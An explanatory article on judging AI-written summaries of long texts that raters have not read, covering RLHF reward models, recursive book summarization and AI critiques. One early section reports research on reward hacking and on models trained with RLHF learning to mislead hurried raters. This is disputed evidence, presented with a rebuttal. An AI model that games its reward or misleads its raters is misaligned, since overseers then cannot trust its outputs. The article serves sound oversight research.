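# Using AI critiques to judge summaries when the rater cannot read the full source

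## Why raters judge summaries of texts they have not read

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can condense a novel, a government report or a folder of documents into a page. Their developers rely on people to judge these summaries. A rater who had read the whole text could check the summary against it line by line, but raters often have not read it because that would take hours and they have only minutes. Researchers have therefore tried to help them, often with a second AI system that has the text and comments on the summary. It is not yet known whether such help lets raters judge correctly without reading the text, or only shifts their trust from the system that wrote the summary to the one that comments on it.

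The *source* is the full text or collection that a summary should represent. The *rater* is the person whose verdict developers use to evaluate or train the model that wrote the summary. The rater's *reading budget* is how much of the source, measured in time or words, they can read before giving that verdict. A *critique* is a written statement that a summary has a particular flaw, such as naming the wrong murderer. A *critic* is a model that has access to the source and writes critiques for the rater.

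### How a verdict trains a model

Developers use human judgments both to evaluate a model and to train it. For evaluation, a rater can score each summary. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), for example, used a scale from 1 to 7 for summaries of whole books.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how to train a summarizing model using reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare two summaries of the same post from the forum site Reddit and pick the better one. The researchers then train a *reward model*, a separate program that takes in a text and a summary and returns a score. They fit the scores to the raters' choices, so that the gap between two summaries' scores gives the logarithm of the odds that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring one. A lead of 1.1 points, for example, means odds of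 about three to one. Finally, the summarizing model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the summarizing model to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The researchers can then collect new comparisons and repeat the process.

A summary's accuracy affects this training only through the rater's choice. If raters notice invented events, summaries containing them lose comparisons and the model writes fewer inventions. But a summary with an unnoticed invention that makes the story run more smoothly wins comparisons, so training makes such inventions more common.

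*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: correctness, which experts without a time limit could establish; the judgment of an individual person in a hurry; and the reward model's imitation of that judgment. Training directly increases only the third. The person's judgment tends to become more favorable too, because the reward model learned from people and shares their blind spots, but correctness may not improve. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gains reward by exploiting a gap between these rewards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a clear example from Atari video games, in which an agent earned increasing reward from a fixed reward model while its actual game score collapsed.

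This is harder to show with human raters, and the evidence from Wen and colleagues' experiment is disputed. They trained a model to answer questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens (the word fragments language models process) and to argue for its answers. Hired raters had three minutes, with the story in front of them, to decide which of two answers was right. After training, raters approved of the model's answers more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points depending on the reward model, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other.

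In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model had received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, never the story. The answering model had worked from a version of the story cut to under 500 tokens, which in some 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, used a newer model and prompted it to reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human raters. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows much about how strong the effect is in ordinary training. With their critique they printed a reply from the original team, who said they had withheld the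 story from the reward model on purpose, to simulate people who have no time to check a long text.

After this, the experiment looks like a weak guide to how a well-run company trains its models. It is a better guide to how someone judges a book summary without the book, since that person also has little to go on except how convincing the text sounds. Chandna and colleagues also ran a version with their newer model but with the story cut and withheld as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The answering model also lacked most of the story, so the judge's ignorance can't fully explain the low accuracy. It seems safe to conclude that a judge without the source gives a model little incentive to be right. How far the model then learns to deceive is unsettled.

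### Hours of reading, minutes for a verdict

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) estimate that a 5,000-word story ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and they gave their participants five minutes. At the same pace, a 100,000-word novel would take five to ten hours, and a rater with five minutes would read at most 1,700 words, less than 2% of the novel.

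Training also needs many judgments. In one experiment on short sections of books, Wu and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons. If each had required a fresh five-hour reading, the raters would have needed 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. One reading can serve for several comparisons of summaries of the same book, but Wu and colleagues still estimated that collecting data on whole books in the naive way would cost over 50 times as much per item as their own method. Short texts avoid this problem. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) estimates that a person needs about ten minutes to evaluate a summary of a short text, and lists this as a limitation of its own experiments, because people can do that without help.

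*Scalable oversight* means supervising models on tasks that people cannot evaluate well unaided. Much of the writing on it concerns future systems that know or can do more than their supervisors. Judging summaries of long texts is a milder case, since the rater lacks time, not ability. It is convenient to study because researchers can give some people only a few minutes, let others read for as long as they like, and use the second group's answers to check how often the first group was right. Bowman and colleagues use a general version of this design, called *sandwiching*, in which the model's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end.

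In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modeling*, an influential idea for supervising such tasks. People first train a model on a task they can judge unaided. That model helps them judge a second model's output on a harder task, the second can help with a third, and so on. Leike and colleagues give the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. A person would have to read each novel to reward it properly, so assistant models summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace character development. People can train each assistant directly because its job is narrower and its output shorter. The scheme assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. It also needs a complete list of assistants, because the novelist model may do anything with an aspect that no assistant checks. At each level the person does a smaller share of the judging and relies more on the models,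 and Leike and colleagues left open whether small errors in the early models grow into larger ones.

### What a rater can judge from the summary alone

Wu and colleagues asked their raters about a summary's coherence, accuracy and coverage of the source. A rater who has not read the book can judge coherence and clarity from the summary alone, by checking whether the sentences follow from one another and whether it is clear who everybody is. Judging accuracy, coverage (whether the important things are there) and emphasis (whether they get the right weight) requires comparing the summary with the source.

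Coverage is perhaps the easiest quality to misjudge, because a summary may show no sign of what it omits. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best-rated summary from Wu and colleagues' largest model trained with human comparisons begins with his 2008 election win, then covers the health-care law, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the operation against Osama bin Laden. It reads smoothly but omits his youth in Hawaii, his marriage, his Senate seat and the primary against Hillary Clinton, all of which the best human-written summary includes. A rater who saw only the model's summary could not tell that the book covers these subjects.

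*BooookScore: A systematic exploration of book-length summarization in the era of LLMs* (2023) describes a protocol for measuring only what a reader can judge without the source. The language model GPT-4 summarized 100 recent books averaging 190,000 tokens. Four annotators with proofreading experience read the summaries but not the books. They highlighted every confusing span and wrote down the question it raised. For example, when a summary said that "a mysterious man" introduced the hero to a doctrine, the annotator asked who the man was. Annotators spent about half an hour on each summary and earned $15 for it.

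Checking a flagged span also requires only the summary. *BooookScore* requires that the span be confusing and that the annotator's question be relevant to it. The summary must not answer the question, explicitly or implicitly, and the question must concern something that, if left unanswered, would make the summary incoherent or the main story hard to follow. When annotators checked one another's flags by these standards, they upheld 79.7% of them. The team did not try to measure how many confusing spans the annotators missed.

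The protocol deliberately leaves out accuracy, on the ground that the books are too long for any existing way of checking it. In one summary, the hero, Proctor, marries his brother Malcolm to a woman named Cynthia, and the annotator asked how a mother and son could marry. A reader can see that something is off without the book, but needs the book to tell which statement is false, or whether the novel is just strange. The protocol's category for omissions covers people and events that the summary mentions but doesn't explain. A summary isn't marked down for cleanly dropping a whole subplot or for clearly reporting the wrong ending.

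Judging summaries on coherence alone can favor the less informative one. One study compared two ways of summarizing a long book: merging summaries of its parts, and updating a running summary as the model moves through the chapters. Annotators found 353 errors in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones, but the updated ones contained more detail, and annotators sometimes preferred them for it. Training a model only on coherence judgments would probably produce summaries that avoid errors by leaving out detail.

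Checking accuracy takes longer than judging coherence, even with good tools. For *FABLES* (2024), a study of whether book summaries are faithful to their books, annotators saw a list of a summary's claims beside the text of the book, which they could scroll and search by keyword. One such task took about 1.5 to 2.5 hours, compared with half an hour for coherence. Keyword search helps annotators check the claims a summary makes, but it is much less useful for finding omissions, because they do not know what to search for.

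Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing sources that the judges can already read with ease. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz*, built a summarizing system and tested it with automatic measures on film scripts, books and government reports. For the human evaluation, they instead used 20 recent research papers on language processing, because they considered it "impractical" for people to read whole long documents from an unfamiliar field. They hired five doctoral students who had published in that area and gave them each paper with two summaries of it. The judges preferred the new system's summaries to those of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models, 88% and 82% of the time, but remarked that the new system's were much longer. After the researchers shortened these from an average of 2,084 words to 1,573, the figures fell to 65% and 60%. Some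 of that drop may be due to lost content and some to the judges' liking for length, but the two effects can't be separated from these figures. The evaluation covered only papers in the judges' own field, so it remains unknown whether people would have approved of the summaries of film scripts and books for good reasons.

Researchers can choose familiar texts for a paper with 20 documents, but a developer who needs verdicts on whatever texts users bring cannot, so the developer's raters need help with sources they will never read. They can read shorter stand-ins for the source, such as summaries of its chapters. They can use critiques that tell them where to look for a flaw, at the risk of over-reliance, which means accepting the critic's view when it is wrong. They can check passages quoted from the source, which software can match word for word against the original. Or they can hear from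 opposing advocates, two models that argue for different verdicts and each have a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

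## Judging a book summary against summaries of its parts

A rater who has no time to read a novel may still have time to read summaries of its chapters. Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built a training method on this idea. Raters judged summaries of short passages against the book's text, and summaries of longer stretches against *input summaries*, which are model-written summaries of parts of a source that raters read in place of the source. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), lists speed as the first advantage. The method saved a great deal of time, but for the longer stretches raters relied on input summaries that could be wrong.

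### From chunks to a whole book

A program cuts the book into chunks of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. An average book yields about 200 chunks. A model summarizes each chunk in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 consecutive summaries, and the same model summarizes the combined text, producing about 20 second-level summaries per book. The program joins up to eight of these for the model to summarize, and the process repeats until one summary covers the whole book. Most books need four rounds. The result is a tree with chunks of the book at the bottom and the final summary at the top. The model receives the book's own text only at the bottom level.

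Each round shrinks the text roughly fivefold to tenfold, though usually less near the top. If 20 second-level summaries become three third-level summaries of at most 384 tokens each, the model writes the final summary from at most 1,152 tokens. That is less than 1% of a book with 200 chunks, and a rater can read it in about five minutes.

A chunk from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the program also supplies earlier summaries from the same level of the tree. When the model summarizes pages 5 and 6, for example, it has the text of those pages and the last of the summaries covering pages 1 to 4. The model was a version of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so this context did not reach far back. Wu and colleagues also tried supplying the preceding text of the book, but the results were worse because the model had too little room to use it.

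### How raters trained the model

The team trained one model to write every summary in the tree, treating each summary as a separate task. The model first learned to imitate good summaries written by people who had read the input for the task. The team then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compared summaries of the same input and the model was penalized for drifting too far from the version trained by imitation. Each task had its own reward, so a chunk summary's reward did not fall if it caused errors in the summary one level up.

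Raters judged coverage, accuracy and coherence. Higher in the tree, they also considered *abstraction*, meaning whether a summary describes larger developments and themes or only lists events. They were asked to judge each summary relative to its length, so that a long one would not be preferred just for containing more.

Training moved up the tree in stages, starting with the opening chunks of books, then adding the first joined summary above those chunks, and finally drawing on tasks from the whole tree. Wu and colleagues chose this order because the model writes the summaries that the upper levels take as input, and they did not want to spend people's time on summaries of bad summaries.

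A rater took about 2.5 minutes to read a chunk and another 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Raters usually made three comparisons per chunk, which spread out the reading time and lowered the average to 1.8 minutes per comparison. Writing a summary of a chunk took 6.5 minutes, including the reading. Across all levels, a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes.

Reading a whole book took over 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took over an hour more. The team estimated that the time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons in the tree would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 books.

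### What people who had read the books thought

Wu and colleagues tested the finished models on the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to Goodreads, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in training. Two people read each book and each wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and each other's. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the models' summaries was better.

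Over 5% of the best model's summaries received 6 points out of 7, and over 15% received 5. OpenAI notes that 6 is similar to the rating of an average human-written summary. But the models' average rating was well below the human average.

The weaker summaries contained serious errors. In Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, Finn dies in a car crash. One model summary, which readers rated 2 out of 7, says the crash kills her best friend Mo, but has Mo attend a wedding two paragraphs later. It also describes Vance as the brother of a boy called Oz, when he is the boyfriend of Oz's sister. Someone who had not read the novel could notice the contradiction about Mo but would have no reason to doubt that Vance and Oz are brothers. Wu and colleagues listed the reported problems roughly by frequency and severity, and put confusion about who did what and how characters are related first. They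 suspected that joining summaries together made this confusion worse.

The benefit of the raters' work at the upper levels is less clear. The large model trained only on the first part of each tree did about as well on whole books as the one trained on the full tree. A later model, trained with more full-tree data, was noticeably worse. Wu and colleagues suggested several causes, including poor inputs at the upper levels, but had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug. These results suggest that collecting more judgments against input summaries brought little, but they don't show that such judgments are useless, because the first part of the tree also includes one task that raters judged this way.

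Some evidence also supports ratings made from the input summaries alone. The team had identified the weaker model from ratings of individual tasks in the tree before people who had read the books confirmed it. The settings for randomness in word choice that worked best on single chunks also worked best for whole books. Averaged over many tasks, such ratings can apparently identify the better of two models. This is easier than judging a single summary correctly, because mistakes about individual summaries can average out. To measure the accuracy of single verdicts, the team would have needed ratings of the same book summaries from people who saw only the input summaries and from people who had read the book. They reported no such comparison.

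### Faithful summaries of wrong inputs

Wu and colleagues told raters to consider only how well a summary represented its direct input. For a summary of a chunk, that input was the book's own text. For higher-level summaries, it was a set of other summaries, usually written by the team's best model at the time. Raters of higher-level summaries were therefore comparing a model's work with earlier work by the same model or a closely related one, and trusting that earlier work as if it were the book.

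The team gives an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the chunk alone does not, and the model summarized it as a request for "her hand in marriage".

Suppose the model combines this chunk summary with a dozen others at the next level and writes two versions of the result. In one, the heroine receives a marriage proposal, and in the other, someone asks her to dance. A rater who follows the instructions will find the proposal in the input and mark the dance as an error. The rater will therefore prefer the false version, and the reward model will be trained on that preference.

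The model could well have produced the correct version, because it sometimes used information about famous books from its training. When the team gave it a *Harry Potter* text with many of the names replaced, it still changed "you-know-who" to Voldemort, although that character now had another name. This information also caused errors. In a summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, the model mentioned characters from the original trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. A rater with only the input summaries would be right to reject those characters, but would also reject the dance, because the input gives no way to tell a correction from an invention.

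More time would not help these raters. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier, raters had three minutes, and haste may have caused some of their mistakes. But a rater in the tree could study the input for a week and still prefer the summary with the marriage proposal, because the input supports it. *Accuracy* in these verdicts means agreement with the input, which is the same as agreement with the book only at the bottom of the tree.

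The same pattern can occur when research agents pass notes from one stage to the next. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) calls it "local coherence under global falsity".

Wu and colleagues found that summaries of whole books received significantly lower ratings than summaries at any single level of the tree. They attribute this to errors that build up from level to level. That probably explains much of the gap, but the two kinds of rating also used different standards. People who had spent 12 hours with a novel knew what a summary left out, while people rating a single level compared the summary with a page or two of text. Some of the gap may come from how hard it is to cover a whole book well in a few hundred words.

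The team also found that raters agreed with one another less often when they considered the input summaries less coherent. If one input summary has Mo dying and another has her at a wedding, one rater may mark down a summary for including the death and another for including the wedding. The reward model then learns from contradictory choices, which the team suggested as one reason that training on the full tree gave disappointing results. But agreement would not prove that the raters were right. They would probably agree on the marriage proposal, because an input that is false but clear causes no confusion.

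### How errors build up across levels

A made-up example shows how far accuracy to the input and accuracy to the book can diverge. Suppose that in every round 5% of the statements in a new summary misreport the input, and that no later round corrects an error. In the simplest case, each statement depends on one statement in the level below, so after four rounds 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the statements are true of the book. But summaries also combine information. If each statement depends on two statements below it and is true only when both are, accuracy falls much faster.

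| Round | Accurate to its input | True of the book, one statement below | True of the book, two statements below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chunks) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 70% |
| 4 (whole book) | 95% | 81% | 46% |

In the simpler case, a final summary of ten statements would contain about 1.9 false ones on average. A rater who compared the summary with its input and made no mistakes would find only the errors from the last round, 0.5 on average. The rater would count the other 1.4 as correct because they faithfully repeat errors from earlier rounds.

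These percentages are not estimates for a real system, where errors are less regular. Most statements in the chunk summaries are left out of the book summary, so many errors disappear along with the details they concern. The model may also correct an error when a later chunk makes the situation clear. But some errors are more likely to survive than the truth would have been. If a chunk summary mistakes an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal, the summary of the whole novel will very likely include the proposal, though it would probably not have mentioned the invitation.

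### Clues and themes that disappear

Even if every summary in the tree is accurate, the final one can miss the point of the book. Wu and colleagues give the example of mystery novels, where an early detail may not seem important until the detective explains the crime. The model that summarizes chapter 3 has earlier summaries but nothing from later chapters. If the chapter mentions that a guest never drinks wine, the model may well leave this out because nothing so far makes it seem important. When a poisoned bottle turns up in chapter 30, later rounds of summarizing cannot recover the clue.

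Themes can disappear in the same way, even when every rater correctly applies the standard they were given. A novel may build up love or resentment through many small signs, each too minor for a summary of its chapter. The guidelines told raters to penalize unimportant details, so they would be right to prefer a summary of each chunk that leaves these signs out. The rater judging the book summary then sees no trace of the theme and cannot object that it is missing.

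The six nonfiction books among the 40 fit this explanation. They ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by the average rating of the models' summaries. Nonfiction chapters may depend less on one another than chapters of a novel do, but six books are too few to establish the reason.

Another of the team's experiments gives a rough idea of how much is lost. They used a collection of questions about books and film scripts and checked by hand whether the final summaries contained the answers. In a sample of 100 questions, the summaries fully answered 10 and allowed a partial answer or a correct inference for another 12. The team then ran the tree again with the question included at every step, so that the model could keep whatever was relevant to it. This time the results fully answered 29 questions and partly answered another 8. Some questions seemed to belong to a different text, and a short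 summary cannot be expected to answer every question about a book. Still, the number of full answers almost tripled because the model already had the question when it summarized the individual parts.

An ordinary summary has no such question to guide it. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn how to divide the task for each book, instead of a program always cutting the book into equal chunks. They expected this to help with some of the lost context, but perhaps not with themes spread thinly through a book.

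### Letting raters go back to the book

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues say that raters would ideally judge each summary against the whole stretch of the book it covers. Raters would still read the input summaries as an aid, and could consult the original text when those summaries were contradictory or confusing. The team thought this would be especially attractive if a model could also answer raters' questions about the text. They decided against it because their models could not take in enough text at once, and because it would have complicated their software and made the raters' task harder.

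This version would be closer to recursive reward modeling, the scheme from Leike and colleagues in which assistant models help a person judge a larger piece of work. In that scheme, the person uses the assistants' output as evidence about the work, whereas in the tree the team built, that output replaced the work the person was supposed to judge.

Access to the book would help a rater most where something looks wrong. A rater who reads that Mo died and then went to a wedding knows what to look up. The marriage proposal looks fine, so a rater who can read only a little of the book would probably not check it, but a critic could point it out.

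Raters can also catch such errors by tracing any statement in the final summary to the input summary it came from, and then down the tree to the original chunk, which takes about 2.5 minutes to read. OpenAI published a tool that lets anyone do this for a set of older books. Raters would have to pick some statements at random, because checking only the suspicious ones would miss the proposal. In the simpler case of the made-up example, three random checks would uncover at least one false statement a little under half the time. Wu and colleagues recommend tracing for relatively isolated facts. It works less well for a claim about a character's development over 300 pages, and it cannot find omissions, since there is no statement to start from.

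A related remedy is to give the model passages from the source when it joins summaries. Ou and Lapata (2025) tested this in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, using the same kind of tree to summarize 194 recent novels and 151 sets of court documents with Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In some versions the passages accompanied the summaries, and in others they replaced the summaries.

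The researchers broke each model summary and an expert-written one into single facts and checked how closely the two sets matched. For the novels, the larger model scored 42.2 out of 100 with the ordinary tree. Its score rose to 45.6 when the program added key sentences from the source to the summaries, and fell to 23.5 when those sentences replaced the summaries. Without the summaries, the model tended to dwell on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. But replacement often scored higher on two other automatic measures, which compare a summary with the source text. This is unsurprising, since a summary written directly from quoted passages tends to resemble them.

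Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand. With the added sentences, 72.7% of the claims were correct, against 59.1% for the ordinary tree and 48.8% with replacement. The first two percentages are consistent with summaries of only 22 claims each, so the difference between them would be three claims. The result is in the direction Wu and colleagues expected, but it concerns a model writing summaries and doesn't show that human raters would gain as much.

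### What longer context windows have changed

GPT-3's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once, was 2,048 tokens. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) used two models that accept a million tokens, enough for all of *The Count of Monte Cristo*. A model with such a window no longer needs a tree of summaries to summarize a novel, but a rater still needs 12 hours to read one. Summarizing in one pass also produces no input summaries, so the rater can't trace the final summary through them unless a model writes them separately.

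Reading the whole book at once should in principle let a model connect a clue in chapter 3 with the solution in chapter 30, but it does not guarantee a more accurate summary. When Ou and Lapata checked claims by hand, 60.0% of those in the one-pass summary were correct, almost the same as for the ordinary tree, though their model is now old and had a context window of only 128,000 tokens. Errors can also build on one another in a single pass. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) notes that in reasoning, an early mistake in one long chain can spread just as a mistake in a subtask can.

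Fu and colleagues compared two ways of summarizing 25 classics. A model either received the full text or wrote from memory, knowing only the title and author. Two models then judged which summary was more complete. For most books, the judges clearly preferred the summary written from the full text. For *Ulysses*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and a few others, at least some combinations of writer and judge favored the summaries from memory. The researchers looked at samples for four of these books and generally agreed with the judges. Some of the summaries that one model had written from the full text of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete. The judges saw only the two summaries and had to decide which contained more, so an invented episode could even have counted in a summary's favor, and the results are weak evidence about accuracy.

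In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) measured how many chapters of a novel its summaries skip. They collected 150 novels with their plot summaries from Wikipedia and had nine models with context windows of over 500,000 tokens summarize the same books. Another model matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters it describes. The human-written summaries skipped 22% of chapters on average. The models skipped 27% when they had the full text and 42% when they had only the title and author. Across all prompts, GPT 5.4 skipped 17% of chapters, fewer than the human writers, and the weakest model skipped 45%.

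Most of the models also gave too much weight to the endings of novels, and did so even more when they had the full text. Raters in 2021 had reported the opposite problem, a focus on earlier material. A rater who hasn't read the book would probably not notice either problem, but a list of matched chapters could show them which parts of the book a summary ignores. The matching is imperfect, and a sentence can refer to the right chapter and still misreport it.

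Longer context windows also remove one obstacle to the remedy that Wu and colleagues put off, because a model can now read the whole source and help judge a summary of it. *LongNovel* (2026) tests how well models do this with Chinese novels and English book chapters. Given a source of up to about 100,000 tokens and a summary, the model must decide whether the summary contains false statements. Half of the summaries do, so guessing scores 0.50. On the longest sources, the best model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, scored 0.83, while GPT-5.2-chat scored 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.67. The test had only 100 summaries of sources that long, so these scores have a margin of error of 0.08 or 0.09 either way.

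Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.76 on sources of about 16,000 tokens and did worse on the longest ones, while DeepSeek-v4-flash did slightly better on the longest sources than on the shortest. One recurring mistake was failing to recognize that a general statement correctly summed up a series of specific actions or conversations. Wu and colleagues wanted this kind of statement in a good book summary. Newer models may do better, but a rater who accepted every verdict from the best model in this test would have been wrong about roughly one summary in six.

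## Critiques that point the rater to a flaw

If a model reports only that a summary contains false statements, a rater who hasn't read the book must either accept the verdict or ignore it. A critique gives a reason that the rater can check. If a critic writes that the marriage proposal in a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* is actually an invitation to dance, the rater can read that scene in a few minutes and see whether the critic is right. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of help at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Their raters found more flaws with critiques than without, but took just as long.

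### Why a critique might save reading

The argument that critiques save reading has four premises:

1. The critic has read the whole source.
2. The critic can find the summary's serious flaws.
3. The critic can put those flaws into words.
4. Confirming a stated flaw takes less reading than finding it.

Saunders and colleagues compare this with software, where checking a reported bug is easier than finding one. For books, this could save raters a great deal of time. At 2.5 minutes per chunk, Wu and colleagues' raters could have checked eight critiques, each about a single chunk, in 20 minutes, a small fraction of the time it takes to read a book. They would have needed to know which chunk to read, which is one reason to attach quotations to critiques.

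A model can have the whole source in its input and still use it poorly. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) tested models that check claims against supplied evidence, and found that their accuracy depended both on having the evidence and on how it was arranged. A rater who hasn't read the full source can't tell from a critique whether the critic overlooked part of it, such as the middle of a novel.

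The critic may also miss serious flaws. The best automatic checker in *FABLES*, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its input, scored 58.2 out of 100 at identifying false claims, on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Newer models are probably better at this, but they may still miss errors when the same model writes the summary and the critiques. The model might have avoided the mistakes it could recognize, so those that remain may be the ones it cannot detect.

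Saunders and colleagues reply that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it, and their results mostly support this. Raters found nothing to criticize in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'. Although the larger models' summaries were harder to fault, their critiques of their own summaries were more often helpful. They saw no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold if a model were trained with reinforcement learning to both write and critique summaries.

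A critic that notices a flaw may still fail to state it, and the team's own measurements, described below, suggest that this happens.

Some flaws take more reading to confirm than others. One sentence from a novel may be enough to show that two characters are not brothers. But one false claim in *FABLES* was that a character named Patricia confronts another named June about a manuscript, and the annotator objected that she never does. No single passage can confirm that, so a rater would have to check every scene where the confrontation might occur. Half of the false claims in the study required indirect reasoning to refute, while the book directly contradicted 37%. One annotator remarked that for claims about style and intent, an accurate citation "would be the whole book".

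There is some direct evidence that judging other people's work is easier than doing the work from scratch. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave 32 graduates multiple-choice exam questions. On Chinese reading comprehension, people working alone were right 71.6% of the time and took 17.8 minutes per question. People who first saw answers from two other people were right 78.7% of the time and took 13.9 minutes. People who also saw two critiques of those answers were right 84.4% of the time and took 10.3 minutes.

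Some of this gain comes from pooling several people's work. A majority vote among five people working alone would have been right 79.7% of the time. With total effort held equal, a vote among people who had seen only the answers matched the final group's accuracy of 84.4%. The final group did save time on this task, but the corresponding group for mathematics took slightly longer than people working alone.

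False critiques are harder to deal with. For *STORYSUMM* (2024), Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues had GPT-4 list possible errors in 96 summaries of very short stories. Hired workers read these lists before judging the summaries. They caught 75% of the summaries with hard-to-detect errors. Three of the researchers, working without the lists, caught 57.5%. But the workers also rejected 42% of the faithful summaries. The comparison is rough because the two groups followed different procedures and the final list of errors drew on the findings of both.

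In one of the stories, a woman curses the narrator's father, "with me as the vessel". GPT-4 objected to a summary that called the narrator a victim of the curse, and the workers agreed, since the woman had cursed the father. The critique was wrong, because the narrator also says that the woman "cursed me to this life". A rater who read only the first passage would have good reason to accept the critique. To reject it, the rater would have to find the second passage, which GPT-4 did not mention.

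### What raters found with eight critiques

Saunders and colleagues used summaries that answer a question about one aspect of a text, such as what happened to a girl named Yafa in the winter of 1990. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, mostly news. For the experiment with raters, the team chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words), longer than those used in training, because they wanted the critiques to have a larger effect.

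Raters had the full passage, which they had not seen before. They were told to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could, but to read only as much of the passage as they needed. They had no time limit and were supposed to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time.

Half of the raters also saw up to eight critiques from the team's best model, with duplicates removed. The program sorted the critiques by the model's estimate of how helpful each was, and displayed the estimates. Raters could click to adopt a critique and then edit it, though they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. The model had learned to write critiques from examples by the same pool of raters, so it mostly helped them be more careful rather than supplying expertise they lacked.

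Each passage and question came with three summaries. The critic model wrote one, a person wrote another honestly, and the same person wrote a third with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Raters who saw AI critiques found more to criticize in all three kinds of summary, about 50% more overall. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and gave these summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 without critiques.

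Most of the additional critiques concerned minor flaws, but raters with help also reported more major and critical ones. Omissions increased more than inaccuracies did. Some of the model's critiques were very minor. In one published sample, all five distinct critiques of a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights were about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals".

A longer list of critiques could simply mean that raters were accepting false ones. The team could check this with the deliberately flawed summaries, because the people who wrote them knew what was wrong with them. These writers read the other raters' critiques, noted whether anyone had found the planted flaw, and judged whether each critique was valid.

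Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help from model critiques and 27% without, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The share of valid critiques barely changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. One planted flaw was the claim that Azerbaijan's interior ministry was responsible for preventing crimes by judges. The rater without help listed two omissions but missed this error, while the rater with help adopted a model critique that identified it.

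This is good evidence that the raters were not just accepting whatever they saw. But because they wrote more critiques with help, the number of invalid ones also rose. The team counted 0.96 valid critiques per summary with help and 0.62 without. Given the percentages above, this implies about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with help and 0.23 without. Even with help, raters missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

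### More flaws in the same six minutes

The detailed times come from an earlier trial by Saunders and colleagues, in which raters saw zero, four or eight critiques. The last column shows the average time divided by the average number of critiques.

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Critiques found | Minutes per critique found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
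| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

With eight critiques, raters found 77% more flaws in the same time. With four, they saved half a minute, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Help also made no appreciable difference to the time taken in the main experiment, once the team adjusted for the number of critiques found. Each additional critique was associated with about one more minute of work.

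These figures show that raters checked the summaries better. If critiques had reduced the reading required, we would expect raters to find the same flaws in less time. Raters may have saved some reading time and spent it looking for more flaws, as the instructions encouraged. But adopting a finished critique also saves the time it takes to think of one and type it, and the figures don't separate time saved on reading from time saved on writing.

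The raters could also have read much of the source with or without help. At the pace Bowman and colleagues assumed, the shortest passages in the main experiment would take 5 to 9 minutes to read, and the longest 9 to 17. The experiment shows that critiques help people who can read much of the source, but it does not show how well they would work for someone who can read almost none of it.

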